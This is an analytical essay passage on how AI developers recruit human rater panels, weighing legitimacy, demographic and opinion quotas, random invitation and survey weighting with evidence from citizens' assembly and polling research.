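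Coyne distinguishes between raters who supply evidence and raters who have authority. If raters only supply evidence, the developer is responsible for the decision, and legitimacy adds little to the statistical case. If they are to have authority, resembling the population is only one of several conditions. The developer would also have to agree in advance to follow the result and tell the raters what was at stake, and an outsider would have to check that the developer kept its word.

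A defender can object that this standard is too strict, because raters have influence even without authority. Twenty-eight people made most of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their preferences may have affected what many users read, and it seems fair to ask why those 28 were chosen and not others. This is probably the best version of the argument from legitimacy. But it supports spreading influence among more people and giving everyone a chance at it, because nearly everyone could make the same complaint about a panel of 28 that matched the census.

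### Cover for decisions made elsewhere

Critics of public participation in technology charge that it makes decisions companies have already made look democratic. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) credit the term "participation washing" to Sloane and colleagues (2022), who used it for projects that benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent. Kim and colleagues reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outsiders. Researchers or practitioners most often recruited the participants, who most often took part while a team was assembling data or after the system was in use. Recruitment details were missing for many projects.

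Suppose a company decides that its chatbot will refuse to discuss abortion. It shows two polite refusals to a panel matched to the American population, asks which is better, and then announces that a representative panel helped shape its abortion policy. Every figure in the announcement could be accurate, but the panel never considered whether the chatbot should refuse. Better quotas would make the announcement more persuasive without changing that. Mansbridge sees a similar danger in legislatures, where voters who share a politician's background may stop checking whether that politician serves their interests.

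Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, raise a related worry about software that summarizes what a population thinks. They argue that a population has no single will to measure, because the result always depends partly on the method. They recommend treating such summaries as compasses that suggest a direction, and warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes after the fact. A rater panel is cruder than the tools they discuss, since it usually records quick choices between fixed options without asking anyone to reflect.

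Defenders reply that a skewed panel is still worse. The company will train its chatbot on somebody's judgements, and replacing a balanced panel with one made up of young men would not give the public the decision about abortion. The company would keep its power, and young men would have more influence over the details. Defenders are right, but their reply shows only that, even if a balanced panel gives the company cover, this is not a reason to prefer a skewed one.

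But the reply compares panels, and the charge concerns what companies say about them. A developer with the better panel can mislead many people by claiming too much for it, while one who says "we asked 300 volunteers, mostly young, which refusal sounded more polite" misleads nobody, even though the panel is worse. Companies can avoid misleading people by publishing what the panel decided and what they had settled beforehand, which costs far less than filling the last quota cells. If demographic traits made no difference to the ratings, the two panels would also produce the same chatbot, and the defender would need another reason to call one worse.

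### Resemblance without different views

If a trait makes no difference to any rating on any topic, a panel without people who have that trait gives exactly the same results as a panel with its full share of them. Hardly anyone would think a panel less legitimate because no redheads happened to sign up. But if a company refused to hire Black raters, most people would think it had done something seriously wrong, even if the ratings came out exactly the same.

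In the second case, the wrong is the exclusion itself, which denies people paid work and a share of influence because of their race and repeats an old insult. This wrong doesn't depend on resemblance, since a company that excluded Black applicants would wrong them even if it filled its panel with people who somehow resembled them in every other way.

In the difficult case between these two, a company excludes nobody, but few Black people sign up, and its panel is 2 per cent Black in a country that is 13 per cent Black. By Mansbridge's test, the next step is to find out why. If the company advertises only in places that few Black people visit, or its screening questions turn them away more often, the low figure is a sign of unequal access, and a minimum quota is a reasonable way to make recruiters deal with it. If Black people had the same opportunity and most preferred to do something else,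 the complaint is much weaker. A developer cannot tell which explanation is true without checking, and the history makes the first likely enough to justify doing so.

A representative panel can also guard against differences that researchers have not yet found. They have tested only some traits on some topics, and groups that agree about cooking may disagree when a chatbot starts answering questions about policing. A developer who has kept a broad panel will already have raters who can reveal the difference. But this benefit depends on the possibility that groups differ. Matching the panel to the public would matter no more than matching the public's hair colour if access was equal and developers knew for certain that groups did not differ.

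## What the public counts as a representative panel

When people choose one person to represent them, they care more about shared politics than about any shared demographic trait. But they also object to panels that leave out women or have too many graduates. This evidence comes from experiments on the perceived legitimacy of citizens' assemblies, councils and legislative committees. These bodies deliberate in public, so the evidence applies only indirectly to rater panels.

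### Choosing one member

In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK which of two invented assembly members would better represent them. Each profile listed the person's gender, age group, ethnicity, education, disability status, region and type of area (rural, suburban or urban). In the first survey, 1,151 people made five choices for a general assembly and five for an assembly on climate change. The general profiles also named a political party, and the climate profiles gave the person's level of climate concern. In a second survey, 576 people made ten choices for a climate assembly, and the profiles showed both party and climate concern.

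In a conjoint experiment like this one, researchers vary many traits at random and work out how much each one affects people's choices. Here, each trait had a 50 per cent chance of matching the respondent's own. If the researchers had drawn profiles from the population instead, a Black respondent or a Plaid Cymru supporter would rarely have seen a match.

The penalty for a mismatch is the difference between how often people chose profiles that matched them on a trait and how often they chose profiles that didn't. A penalty of 34 points means they chose about 67 per cent of the matching profiles and 33 per cent of the others.

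The penalties in the table are in percentage points and may be off by about a point. They are calculated from each trait's share of the total penalty and the penalty for each age group, both of which Kalayci and colleagues report.

| Trait that differs | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, party and concern shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 34 | not shown | 20 |
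| Climate concern | not shown | 32 | 16 |
| Age group | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Region | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Education | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Gender | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Type of area | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Disability status | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the general assembly, belonging to a different party counted against a candidate slightly more than being of a different age group, gender and ethnicity combined. A standard quota uses those three traits, so a developer who fills one matches the public on traits that people care about less than politics.

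Demographics still mattered. If the penalties add up, a candidate who shared only a respondent's party would lose to one who shared everything except party, because the penalties for differing on the other seven traits total about 59 points. Kalayci and colleagues also tried to predict the choices of people whose answers they had set aside. In the second survey, a simple model using only the seven demographic and geographic traits was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding party and climate concern raised this to 69 per cent.

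The question's wording may have made demographics look more important than they are. Respondents had to pick the person who would better represent them "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns". The introduction also told them that people who don't take part can be represented by someone with a similar background. A question that asked only who would represent them better might have produced smaller penalties for age or region. Party still mattered more than demographics, despite this encouragement to think about background.

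The average penalties for ethnicity and gender need particular care. About 86 per cent of the first sample was white, so the ethnicity penalty mostly shows how white Britons react to candidates who aren't white. It is weak evidence of how much Black or Asian Britons want a member of their own group, which matters more to the case for protecting minorities. Gender had a third category, "Other", so the gender penalty isn't simply a comparison of men with women. From the researchers' description of the method, it seems that about half of all gender mismatches involved that category.

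### Women and young people

Some groups cared more than others about sharing a trait with their representative. For the general assembly, a gender mismatch lowered support for a candidate by 12.4 points among women and 4.6 among men. An age mismatch lowered it by 20.8 points among people aged 16 to 29 and by between 10 and 12 points in each older group. Young people also minded a large age gap more than a small one.

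Kalayci and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They did not formally test the differences or correct for the number of comparisons, and they picked out the clearest patterns after looking at several. A rough check using their published margins of error puts the gap between women and men at about three and a half times its standard error. The second survey found a gap of similar size in a separate sample, with penalties of 6.3 points among women and 0.1 among men, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The age pattern is less certain. The youngest group again had the largest penalty in the second survey, at 12.1 points, but its lead over the other groups was small enough to be due to chance.

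If the pattern for women is real, having too few women on a panel lowers women's support for it more than having too few men lowers men's support.

### Panels without women

Someone who doesn't mind whether a particular panel member shares their sex might still object to a panel with no women. In *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018) tested reactions to whole panels in an experiment. A representative sample of Americans read an invented news story about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing penalties for sexual harassment. The committee had either eight men or four men and four women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties.

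The researchers asked separately about the decision and about how the committee had reached it. Respondents thought better of a decision to lower the penalties if women had taken part, but women's participation made no difference to their opinion of a decision to raise them. Whichever way the committee decided, respondents trusted the balanced committee more and thought its procedure fairer. Both Republicans and Democrats preferred the balanced committee.

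The preference for a fair procedure also held when the topic was the mistreatment of farm animals. Respondents presumably didn't think women had a special interest in that topic, so they seem to have valued women's inclusion for its own sake. This is the best evidence here that the public may want a group on a panel even when they don't expect its members to judge differently. It isn't conclusive, because some respondents may still have assumed women would bring a different view.

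Men reacted at least as strongly as women. In a 2017 article for the politics website Good Authority, the same researchers reported that when the committee lowered the penalties, having women on it raised men's agreement with the decision twice as much as it raised women's. They attributed the difference to women's stronger opinions about harassment, which made women less likely to change their minds because of who was on the committee.

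*Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2025) reports a later experiment in which more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies read about an eight-member city council that introduced compulsory workplace training. The council was all male, half female with no explanation, or half female because a rule required parties to run equal numbers of men and women. The table shows how much higher respondents rated each balanced council than the all-male one when the training was about sexual harassment, measured in standard deviations of ratings within a country.

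| Council | Fairness of the decision | Fairness of the procedure and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Half female, no explanation | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Half female because of a quota | 0.23 | 0.74 |

An effect of 0.85 is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average person who read about the balanced council would rate the procedure higher than about 80 per cent of those who read about the all-male one. But one of the three questions behind this measure began, "Thinking for a moment about the gender composition of the council". That wording drew attention to what the researchers had varied, so people would probably react less without it. The questions about the decision had no such reminder, and the effect there was about a third as large.

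The two experiments' results also differ on one point. In the American experiment, women's presence didn't improve opinions of a decision that favoured women's rights. In the 12-country experiment, it improved opinions of the training rule, even though that rule was also meant to protect women. The later experiment covered more countries and used a different policy, and either could explain the difference.

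When respondents learned that a quota had produced the balance, the balanced council kept about 87 per cent of its advantage in ratings of procedure. This counts against the warning, sometimes made by critics of demographic quotas, that the public will see them as artificial. The evidence is only indirect because this quota applied to candidates whom voters could still reject, while a rater quota determines who gets a place.

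Both experiments compared panels that were half female with panels that had no women. They can't show how people would react to a panel that was 40 per cent female, which is closer to the imbalance that a quota on a rater panel usually corrects.

### Smaller imbalances

Germann (2024), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested smaller imbalances with 1,308 people in Ireland. They first gave their opinion on a universal basic income of €200 a week, then read that parliament had decided the question, either alone or after a citizens' assembly had made a recommendation. The assembly and parliament always went against the respondent's view, because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however it was made.

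In one version, the assembly closely mirrored the Irish population. In the others, it overrepresented either university graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income, by 5 or 20 percentage points. Respondents then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. Their ratings are shown here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who took part in the decision | Fairness | Acceptance |
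|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Parliament and a representative assembly | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Assembly with 5 points too many graduates | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Assembly with 20 points too many graduates | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Assembly with 5 points too many opponents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Assembly with 20 points too many opponents | 0.34 | 0.37 |

People saw the process as much fairer when it included a representative assembly than when parliament decided alone. Over-representing graduates or opponents by only five points removed about half of that gain, and over-representing opponents by 20 points removed all of it.

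Respondents marked the process down heavily for including too many graduates, out of proportion to any effect the extra graduates could have had on the assembly's initial opinion. If graduates and other people differed by ten percentage points in their support for basic income, five points too many graduates would shift the assembly's average support by half a point. A fair lottery for an assembly of 100 would also miss the true share of graduates by five points or more about a quarter of the time.

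Respondents may have been reacting to the explanation rather than the numbers. Everyone who read about an unbalanced assembly was told that "there were problems with recruitment", and those who read about the representative one were told that there were none. This would explain why over-representing graduates by 20 points did hardly more damage than over-representing them by five. An experiment that gave the assembly's makeup without calling it a problem could show which of the two people were reacting to.

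The larger imbalance did more harm when it concerned opinions than when it concerned education, which fits the preference for shared politics that Kalayci and colleagues found. But the design made a larger effect more likely for opinion, because the extra members always disagreed with the respondent, while the extra graduates were often people like the respondent, since 60 per cent of the sample had completed third-level education. A fairer test would give each respondent an assembly with too few people of their own educational level.

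Germann also found that a representative assembly raised fairness ratings by about 0.25 among supporters of basic income, compared with 0.08 among opponents. A representative panel may therefore do little to win over some of the people who dislike its decision.

Reactions can also depend on what people already think of citizens' assemblies. Luxembourg's government commissioned one on climate policy in 2022, and in a survey experiment afterwards, members of the public learned about its makeup. People who had been neutral about such assemblies or opposed to them became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that the assembly fairly represented groups including their own. Support among people who were already enthusiastic could fall if social groups or political views were missing.

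### A member like me and a panel like us

*How minipublics can help democracy* (Van Dijk, Pow and Marien) reports that people outside an assembly are more likely to support it and its conclusions when they see its members as "people like them". The finding comes from a survey in Northern Ireland about an assembly on the region's constitutional future. The link may partly run the other way, because people who like the idea of an assembly, or expect to like its conclusions, may be more inclined to see its members as similar to themselves.

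"People like me" could also mean several things. The British choices suggest that it refers more to people who share my politics than to people who share my age or ethnicity. But respondents were choosing one representative at a time, and a panel has many members. Some people may feel well represented by a single member out of 100 and have no view on the other 99, while others may care mainly about the 99. One British respondent doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability should count in choosing a personal representative, "apart from ensuring that there is representation from these groups".

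The findings on men suggest that this attitude is common. British men gave up only 4.6 points for a gender mismatch in one survey and almost nothing in the other, so they cared little about being represented by a man. But American men disliked all-male committees. The two groups answered different questions in different countries, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a man can consistently be happy for a woman to represent him and think it unfair to women to leave them all out.

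An organiser therefore can't use the size of an individual penalty to work out how many places a group should have. If people want at least one member who shares their party, an assembly needs someone from every party, but not necessarily in proportion to votes. If they want the panel as a whole to be fair, proportions may matter even for traits that hardly affect anyone's choice of representative. Kalayci and colleagues leave open how people combine judgements about single members into one about the whole panel.

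Respondents' individual choices give organisers a reason to look beyond age, sex and ethnicity. When the second British survey asked for further traits, 27 people named qualities such as listening and openness, the most common suggestion. Another 22 mentioned income, class or similar circumstances, and 20 mentioned work. Recruiters can set quotas for income or occupation fairly easily, but willingness to listen is much harder to recruit for, and raters who never meet have no chance to listen to each other.

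### From assemblies to rater panels

The public might judge a rater panel more leniently than an assembly. The committees, councils and assemblies in these experiments made or recommended public policy, and respondents knew what was at stake. Much less is at stake when a rater chooses between two recipes. Many people would probably not care about the demographic mix of a panel that compares recipes, but they might react to an all-white panel rating racist jokes much as Americans reacted to an all-male committee on harassment.

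It is also unclear whether the public would want raters to share their politics. The British respondents were choosing people to make recommendations on public issues, where party predicts well what someone will say. The public may well care which parties the raters support when the responses are about immigration or abortion, but for most other responses party may matter no more than region does.

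People can react to a panel's makeup only if someone tells them about it. In all of these experiments, a short text described the panel, and respondents could not check it. The results therefore measure the effect of announcing that a body is balanced. A company that falsely claimed to have a representative panel would presumably get the same benefit until someone found out, so perceived legitimacy does not prove normative legitimacy. A company that recruits by quota but never publishes the panel's makeup would gain no perceived legitimacy from it.

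For a company that does publish the mix, public opinion is a reason to use quotas, however weakly traits predict ratings. People in Ireland objected to an imbalance that would barely have moved the assembly's average opinion. If chatbot users feel the same way, an imbalance too small to matter statistically could still damage trust in the panel. Quotas on age, sex and ethnicity would prevent some of these objections, but not objections to an imbalance of opinion, since Kalayci and colleagues found that demographic quotas did not reliably balance views on climate change.

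Researchers could test this directly by adapting Germann's design. Respondents would first say how a chatbot should answer a disputed question, then learn that the company had trained it to answer differently after consulting a panel of raters. Different respondents would read about panels with different shares of women, ethnic minorities or supporters of each party, and some would read that the company had used only its own staff. Half the respondents could get a political question and half a question about cooking. By Germann's calculations, about 200 people for each version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, a little less than the fall in fairness caused by a five-point excess of graduates.

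## Recruiting by opinion or at random instead

A developer who wants a rater panel to resemble the public, but thinks demographic quotas are a poor way to achieve this, could instead set quotas on relevant opinions, such as tolerance of offensive language, or invite people at random from the whole population. An opinion quota works well if the developer picks the right opinion and knows how common it is among the public. Random invitations can bring the panel closer to the public on traits that nobody thought to measure, even though most people decline them.

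### A quota on climate concern

In their first British survey, Kalayci and colleagues also asked the 1,151 respondents how concerned they were about climate change, on a four-level scale from "not at all" to "very". They then used these people as a pool to test whether quotas on other traits would give a panel the right mix of concern. They drew 250 panels of 40 people by each of four methods: at random, with quotas on the seven demographic and geographic traits, with those quotas plus one on party, and with all of those plus one on concern. Each quota allowed one person more or fewer than the target.

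They measured a panel's error as

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\left|s_\ell-r_\ell\right|$$

where s_ℓ is the share of the panel at concern level ℓ and r_ℓ is the share of the pool at that level. This equals the share of the panel who would have to hold a different level of concern for panel and pool to match. In the pool, 38 per cent were very concerned, 44 per cent fairly, 15 per cent not very and 4 per cent not at all. A panel with 20, 14, 5 and 1 members at those levels has an error of 0.12, because the organiser would have to swap about five very concerned members for less concerned ones.

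| Quotas | Mean error | Middle 90 per cent of panels | Members out of place, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 0.094 | 0.031 to 0.172 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 0.095 | 0.028 to 0.185 | 3.8 |
| Demographic traits and party | 0.091 | 0.037 to 0.165 | 3.6 |
| Demographic traits, party and concern | 0.035 | 0.015 to 0.060 | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas did nothing for the balance of concern. Adding party did almost nothing either, although 69 per cent of Green supporters in the pool were very concerned and only 15 per cent of Reform UK supporters were. The formula for chance error explains why. Party and concern had a Cramér's V of 0.26. Its square, about 0.07, plays the part of R² here, and a quota on a trait with an R² of 0.07 shrinks the typical error by only 3 or 4 per cent. That would take 0.094 to about 0.091, the figure in the table. (The close match is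 partly luck, since an average over 250 panels can easily be off by 0.003.)

The quota on concern looks more useful here than it would be to most developers, because panels of 40 are small. A random panel of about 300, drawn from a large population with the same mix of views, would match the quota panel of 40's average error of 0.035.

Kalayci and colleagues also compared each panel with the pool of Prolific volunteers it came from, so their test covers only chance error. It can't show how well quotas would correct a skewed pool, where a party quota could help much more. If the 1,151 respondents were the whole public and Green supporters were twice as likely as everyone else to sign up as raters, 41.5 per cent of volunteers would be very concerned, instead of 37.8 per cent. A party quota would remove this bias completely, provided the Greens who signed up had typical views for Greens.

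### Political variables in surveys

Pollsters have long worked with skewed pools of respondents, and they can check some results against official figures. In 2016, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, collected more than 30,000 interviews through three companies that survey online volunteers. All three filled the same demographic quotas. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from government surveys, such as the shares of adults who smoke or who voted.

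Despite the quotas, the samples missed these benchmarks by 8.4 percentage points on average. Reweighting on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region reduced the error to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian to the weighting removed another 1.4 points on average. The best method still left an error of 6 points. With the simplest method, samples of 2,000 and 8,000 had the same average error of 6.3 points.

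The political variables helped most with political questions. For voting and contact with public officials, reweighting on both demographic and political variables cut the average error from 22.3 points to 10.6, and demographics alone accounted for only 2.9 points of the reduction. The improvement is less impressive because voter registration is one of the political variables, and people who aren't registered mostly can't vote. The political variables made little difference for family and personal characteristics, and made the results slightly worse for personal finances.

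Newer evidence comes from election polls. For AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2025), a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research took the raw data from 59 polling samples and reweighted them all in the same way. In the 56 samples for which the polling firms had also supplied their own weights, the unweighted data overstated the Democrats' lead by 8.6 points on average. Weighting on demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding people's 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4. (Eleven samples had no record of the 2020 vote. Leaving them out puts the demographic figure at 5.1.)

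Political variables therefore removed more bias than demographics in Pew's samples but less in the election polls. That may be because Pew's suppliers had already filled demographic quotas, so reweighting on the same traits had little left to correct. In both cases the political variables removed some bias that demographics had missed.

An opinion quota will probably help a rater panel less than past votes help an election poll. Most people vote for the same party in consecutive elections, so a past vote predicts the next one well. Nothing on a recruiter's form predicts as well which of two chatbot responses someone will prefer. Even for elections, AAPOR found that using past votes had inconsistent effects, and some polling firms were about as accurate without them.

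### Problems with opinion quotas

A developer who sets a quota on sex can look up the right share in a census, but few such figures exist for opinions. No American government survey measures party or ideology, so Mercer and colleagues had to build an artificial population, using a statistical model to fill in people's politics from other surveys. Since 2020, according to the survey company SSRS, organisations such as Pew have run surveys to supply population figures for party identification. A developer who wanted a figure for tolerance of swearing would probably have to pay for a survey.

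The figures also disagree and go out of date. Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, compares two sources on Americans who call themselves independents. Pew estimates that independents who lean Democratic make up 19 per cent of adults, those who lean Republican 15 per cent and those who lean neither way 10 per cent. The polling firm Verasight's estimates are 13, 10 and 16 per cent. Republicans made up a larger share of adults in 2024 and 2025 than in 2026, so using the 2026 figure alone instead of a three-year average lowers their share by about three points.

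The right opinion to recruit by also depends on the topic. Climate concern suits a panel on climate policy, and tolerance of offensive language suits a panel on toxicity, but neither is likely to matter for a panel judging recipes. A developer whose raters judge every kind of response has to pick a few opinions and leave the others to chance. Kalayci and colleagues' results suggest that one opinion can't be relied on to stand in for another, since party hardly helped with climate concern even though the two are related.

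People can also misreport an opinion to get a place. If volunteers learn that a paid study still needs climate sceptics, some will claim to be sceptics, and the panel will look balanced while containing too few real ones. Pollsters accept a milder form of this risk. According to Good Authority's *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024*, about three-quarters of national polls that year weighted on past vote or party, compared with a quarter in 2016, despite worries that respondents forget or misreport how they voted. Some pollsters have found these answers highly accurate. But would-be raters have more reason to misreport, because an honest answer may lose them a paid place, whereas a poll respondent's payment doesn't depend on how they say they voted.

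One remedy is to collect opinions when people join the platform, before anyone knows what the answers will be used for. But stored answers become outdated, and views about AI may change faster than party loyalty.

To recruit by opinion, a developer needs to know people's opinions before they start rating. Prolific could identify HUMAINE's judging styles only from votes that people had already cast. A developer who wanted to recruit by judging style could first pay every volunteer to rate 20 trial responses, then set quotas based on the results. To know how many tolerant and sensitive raters the panel should have, the developer would also have to give the trial to a sample of the public that hadn't volunteered to test chatbots.

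### Inviting people at random

If an organiser draws k people at random from a population of n and everyone drawn takes part, each person has a k/n chance of a place. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that every group then gets its population share on average. That includes combinations such as young rural women, and people who share a trait nobody recorded, such as a strong dislike of sarcasm. Quotas can't guarantee this, because they cover only the traits somebody chose.

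Only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to join a citizens' panel agree. Response rates for survey panels are no higher. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by post from randomly drawn home addresses, and a 2026 survey on AI had a response rate of 3 per cent over all stages. Even when invitations are random, the people who accept are volunteers and can differ from everyone else.

Flanigan and colleagues propose a way to correct for this. Let q_i be the chance that person i joins the pool of volunteers after receiving an invitation. The organiser then selects from the pool so that person i's chance of a place is

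$$\pi_i=k\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_{j}1/q_j}$$

where the sum runs over everyone in the pool. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of accepting is 2.5 times as likely to be selected from the pool as someone with a 5 per cent chance. This offsets their lower chance of being in the pool, so the two have about the same chance overall. The researchers prove that with enough invitations, everybody's chance comes close to at least k/n, while the panel also meets demographic quotas approximately.

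The weak point is that nobody can observe q_i, a person's chance of accepting. Flanigan and colleagues estimate it by comparing the pool's traits with those in a general population survey, so they can correct only for traits recorded in both. If people who dislike sarcasm rarely accept and neither source records this dislike, the panel will still have too few of them. The proof also requires everyone to have some chance of accepting.

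Inviting people at random still seems to improve accuracy a good deal. In 2021, Pew Research Center put the same questions to about 5,000 people from each of three randomly recruited panels and three samples of online volunteers. The volunteer samples had quotas on age, gender, ethnicity and education, and Pew reweighted all six samples in the same way. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the random panels missed 28 benchmarks by 2.6 points on average, and the volunteer samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of benchmarks, the average errors were 3.6 points for the random panels and 11.2 for the volunteers. In *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023), volunteers also reported worse health than randomly recruited respondents, and demographic reweighting only partly closed the gap.

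Random recruitment may not be the only reason the randomly recruited panels were more accurate. Pew attributes much of the error in the volunteer samples to people who made little or no effort to answer truthfully. About 8 per cent of volunteers, and 15 per cent of those under 30, said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 or 2 per cent on the randomly recruited panels. Screening out careless raters might therefore provide some of the benefit without random recruitment. The randomly recruited panels also had a weakness. All three overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because politically active people are more willing to join.

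Random recruitment costs more, too. At a response rate of 3 per cent, a panel of 300 takes about 10,000 invitations. Some people who accept will need help with the technology. Pew interviewed 189 of the 5,119 people in its 2026 survey by telephone. Comparing two long chatbot responses that way would be awkward, so a developer might have to lend people a device and teach them to use it. Pew spreads the cost by surveying the same people repeatedly. A developer could do the same, though experienced raters may come to judge responses differently from the public.

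### Attitudes to AI in two samples

Smoking and voting are very different from what raters judge, but attitudes to AI are closer. In late 2024, the survey AI, Morality, and Sentience compared these attitudes in two American samples. One had 1,099 people from Ipsos and similar panels, matched to the census on six traits, including education and income. The other was Prolific's standard "representative sample" of 1,510 people, which had no quotas on education or income.

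| | Ipsos and similar panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Has no experience with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |
| Believes that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Has no religion, or is agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |
| Did not finish high school | 10% | 1% |
| Has an income of $100,000 or more | 47% | 6% |

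Prolific's sample was close to the census on age and sex but was only 8 per cent Hispanic, compared with 19 per cent in the census. After the researchers weighted the answers to census figures, the two samples still differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. Prolific's respondents showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it.

Adding a quota on experience with AI would probably not have closed the gaps between platforms. The researchers estimated that differences in age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI together explained only about 4 per cent of the gap in moral concern. Correcting for the same differences would have widened the gap in perceived threat. Both gaps came mainly from other differences between the people on each platform, which the survey hadn't measured.

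The gaps don't show how wrong Prolific's sample was, because the comparison sample wasn't random either and had too many high earners (the census puts 39 per cent of Americans in the top income bracket). There is also no official figure for how many Americans want to ban sentient AI. But the nine-point difference on that question does show how much a result can depend on the supplier, even when both suppliers match their samples on demographics. By a rough estimate posted with the results, the Ipsos sample cost 40 to 50 per cent more than Prolific's and took about twice as long to collect.

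Whom the panel is meant to represent also matters. In Prolific's sample, 64 per cent of people had already talked to an AI. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know what the public would accept, but less of a concern for one who wants to know what chatbot users prefer.

### Combining the methods

A developer can use several of these methods together, since they serve different aims.

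| Method | What it is good for | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum numbers from the main demographic groups | Fair access, separate results for each group, and public trust in the panel | Unusual opinions among the volunteers in each group |
| One or two quotas on topic-specific traits | Removing composition bias on the traits most closely tied to the ratings | Opinions with no quota |
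| Reweighting | Correcting imbalances that remain after recruitment | Groups with hardly any raters |
| A larger panel | Reducing chance error and measuring small groups better | Composition bias and self-selection |
| Random invitations | Giving everyone a chance of a place and reducing differences that nobody has measured | Differences between people who accept and people who refuse |

For a panel that judges chatbots in general, chatbot use is a reasonable topic-specific trait with a published benchmark. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, including 61 per cent of those under 30 and 19 per cent of those aged 65 or over. A quota on age alone might bring in 100 people aged 65 or over who nearly all use ChatGPT, when about 81 of them should be non-users. The target would need regular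 updating, since the overall figure was 34 per cent a year earlier (though Pew had also changed the wording of the question). As the comparison with Ipsos shows, a panel balanced on contact with AI may still be unbalanced in its attitudes to AI.

A developer can add a quota for an opinion without filling every combination of traits. Crossing an opinion that has four levels with Prolific's 50 demographic cells would make 200 cells, and a panel of 600 would average three people in each. The developer could instead set a separate total for each level of the opinion, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do for the traits they select on. Reweighting can correct any remaining imbalance. Weighting on more variables usually widens the margin of error, but Pew Research Center (2018) found that adding political variables to demographic ones widened it only slightly. Mercer and colleagues found that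 the choice of variables mattered more than the statistical method.

For its 2026 survey on AI, Pew combined several of these methods. It recruited respondents at random, oversampled Asian Americans to measure their opinions more precisely, then weighted them back to their share of the population. The oversampling and weighting raised the margin of error for the 5,119 respondents to 1.6 points, about what a simple random sample of 3,750 would give.

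Few developers will pay to recruit every rater at random, but they could use a small random sample to check how far to trust a cheaper panel. The developer would recruit about 400 people by random invitation and have them judge some of the same responses as the usual volunteers. If the volunteer panel is large, this comparison would detect a gap of about seven percentage points on a single yes-or-no judgement roughly four times in five. Averaging over many responses could reveal a smaller bias that ran in one direction. The 400 would still be people who had agreed to take part, but the developer could use their ratings to estimate the error in the volunteers' ratings, which matching a panel to the census can't do.
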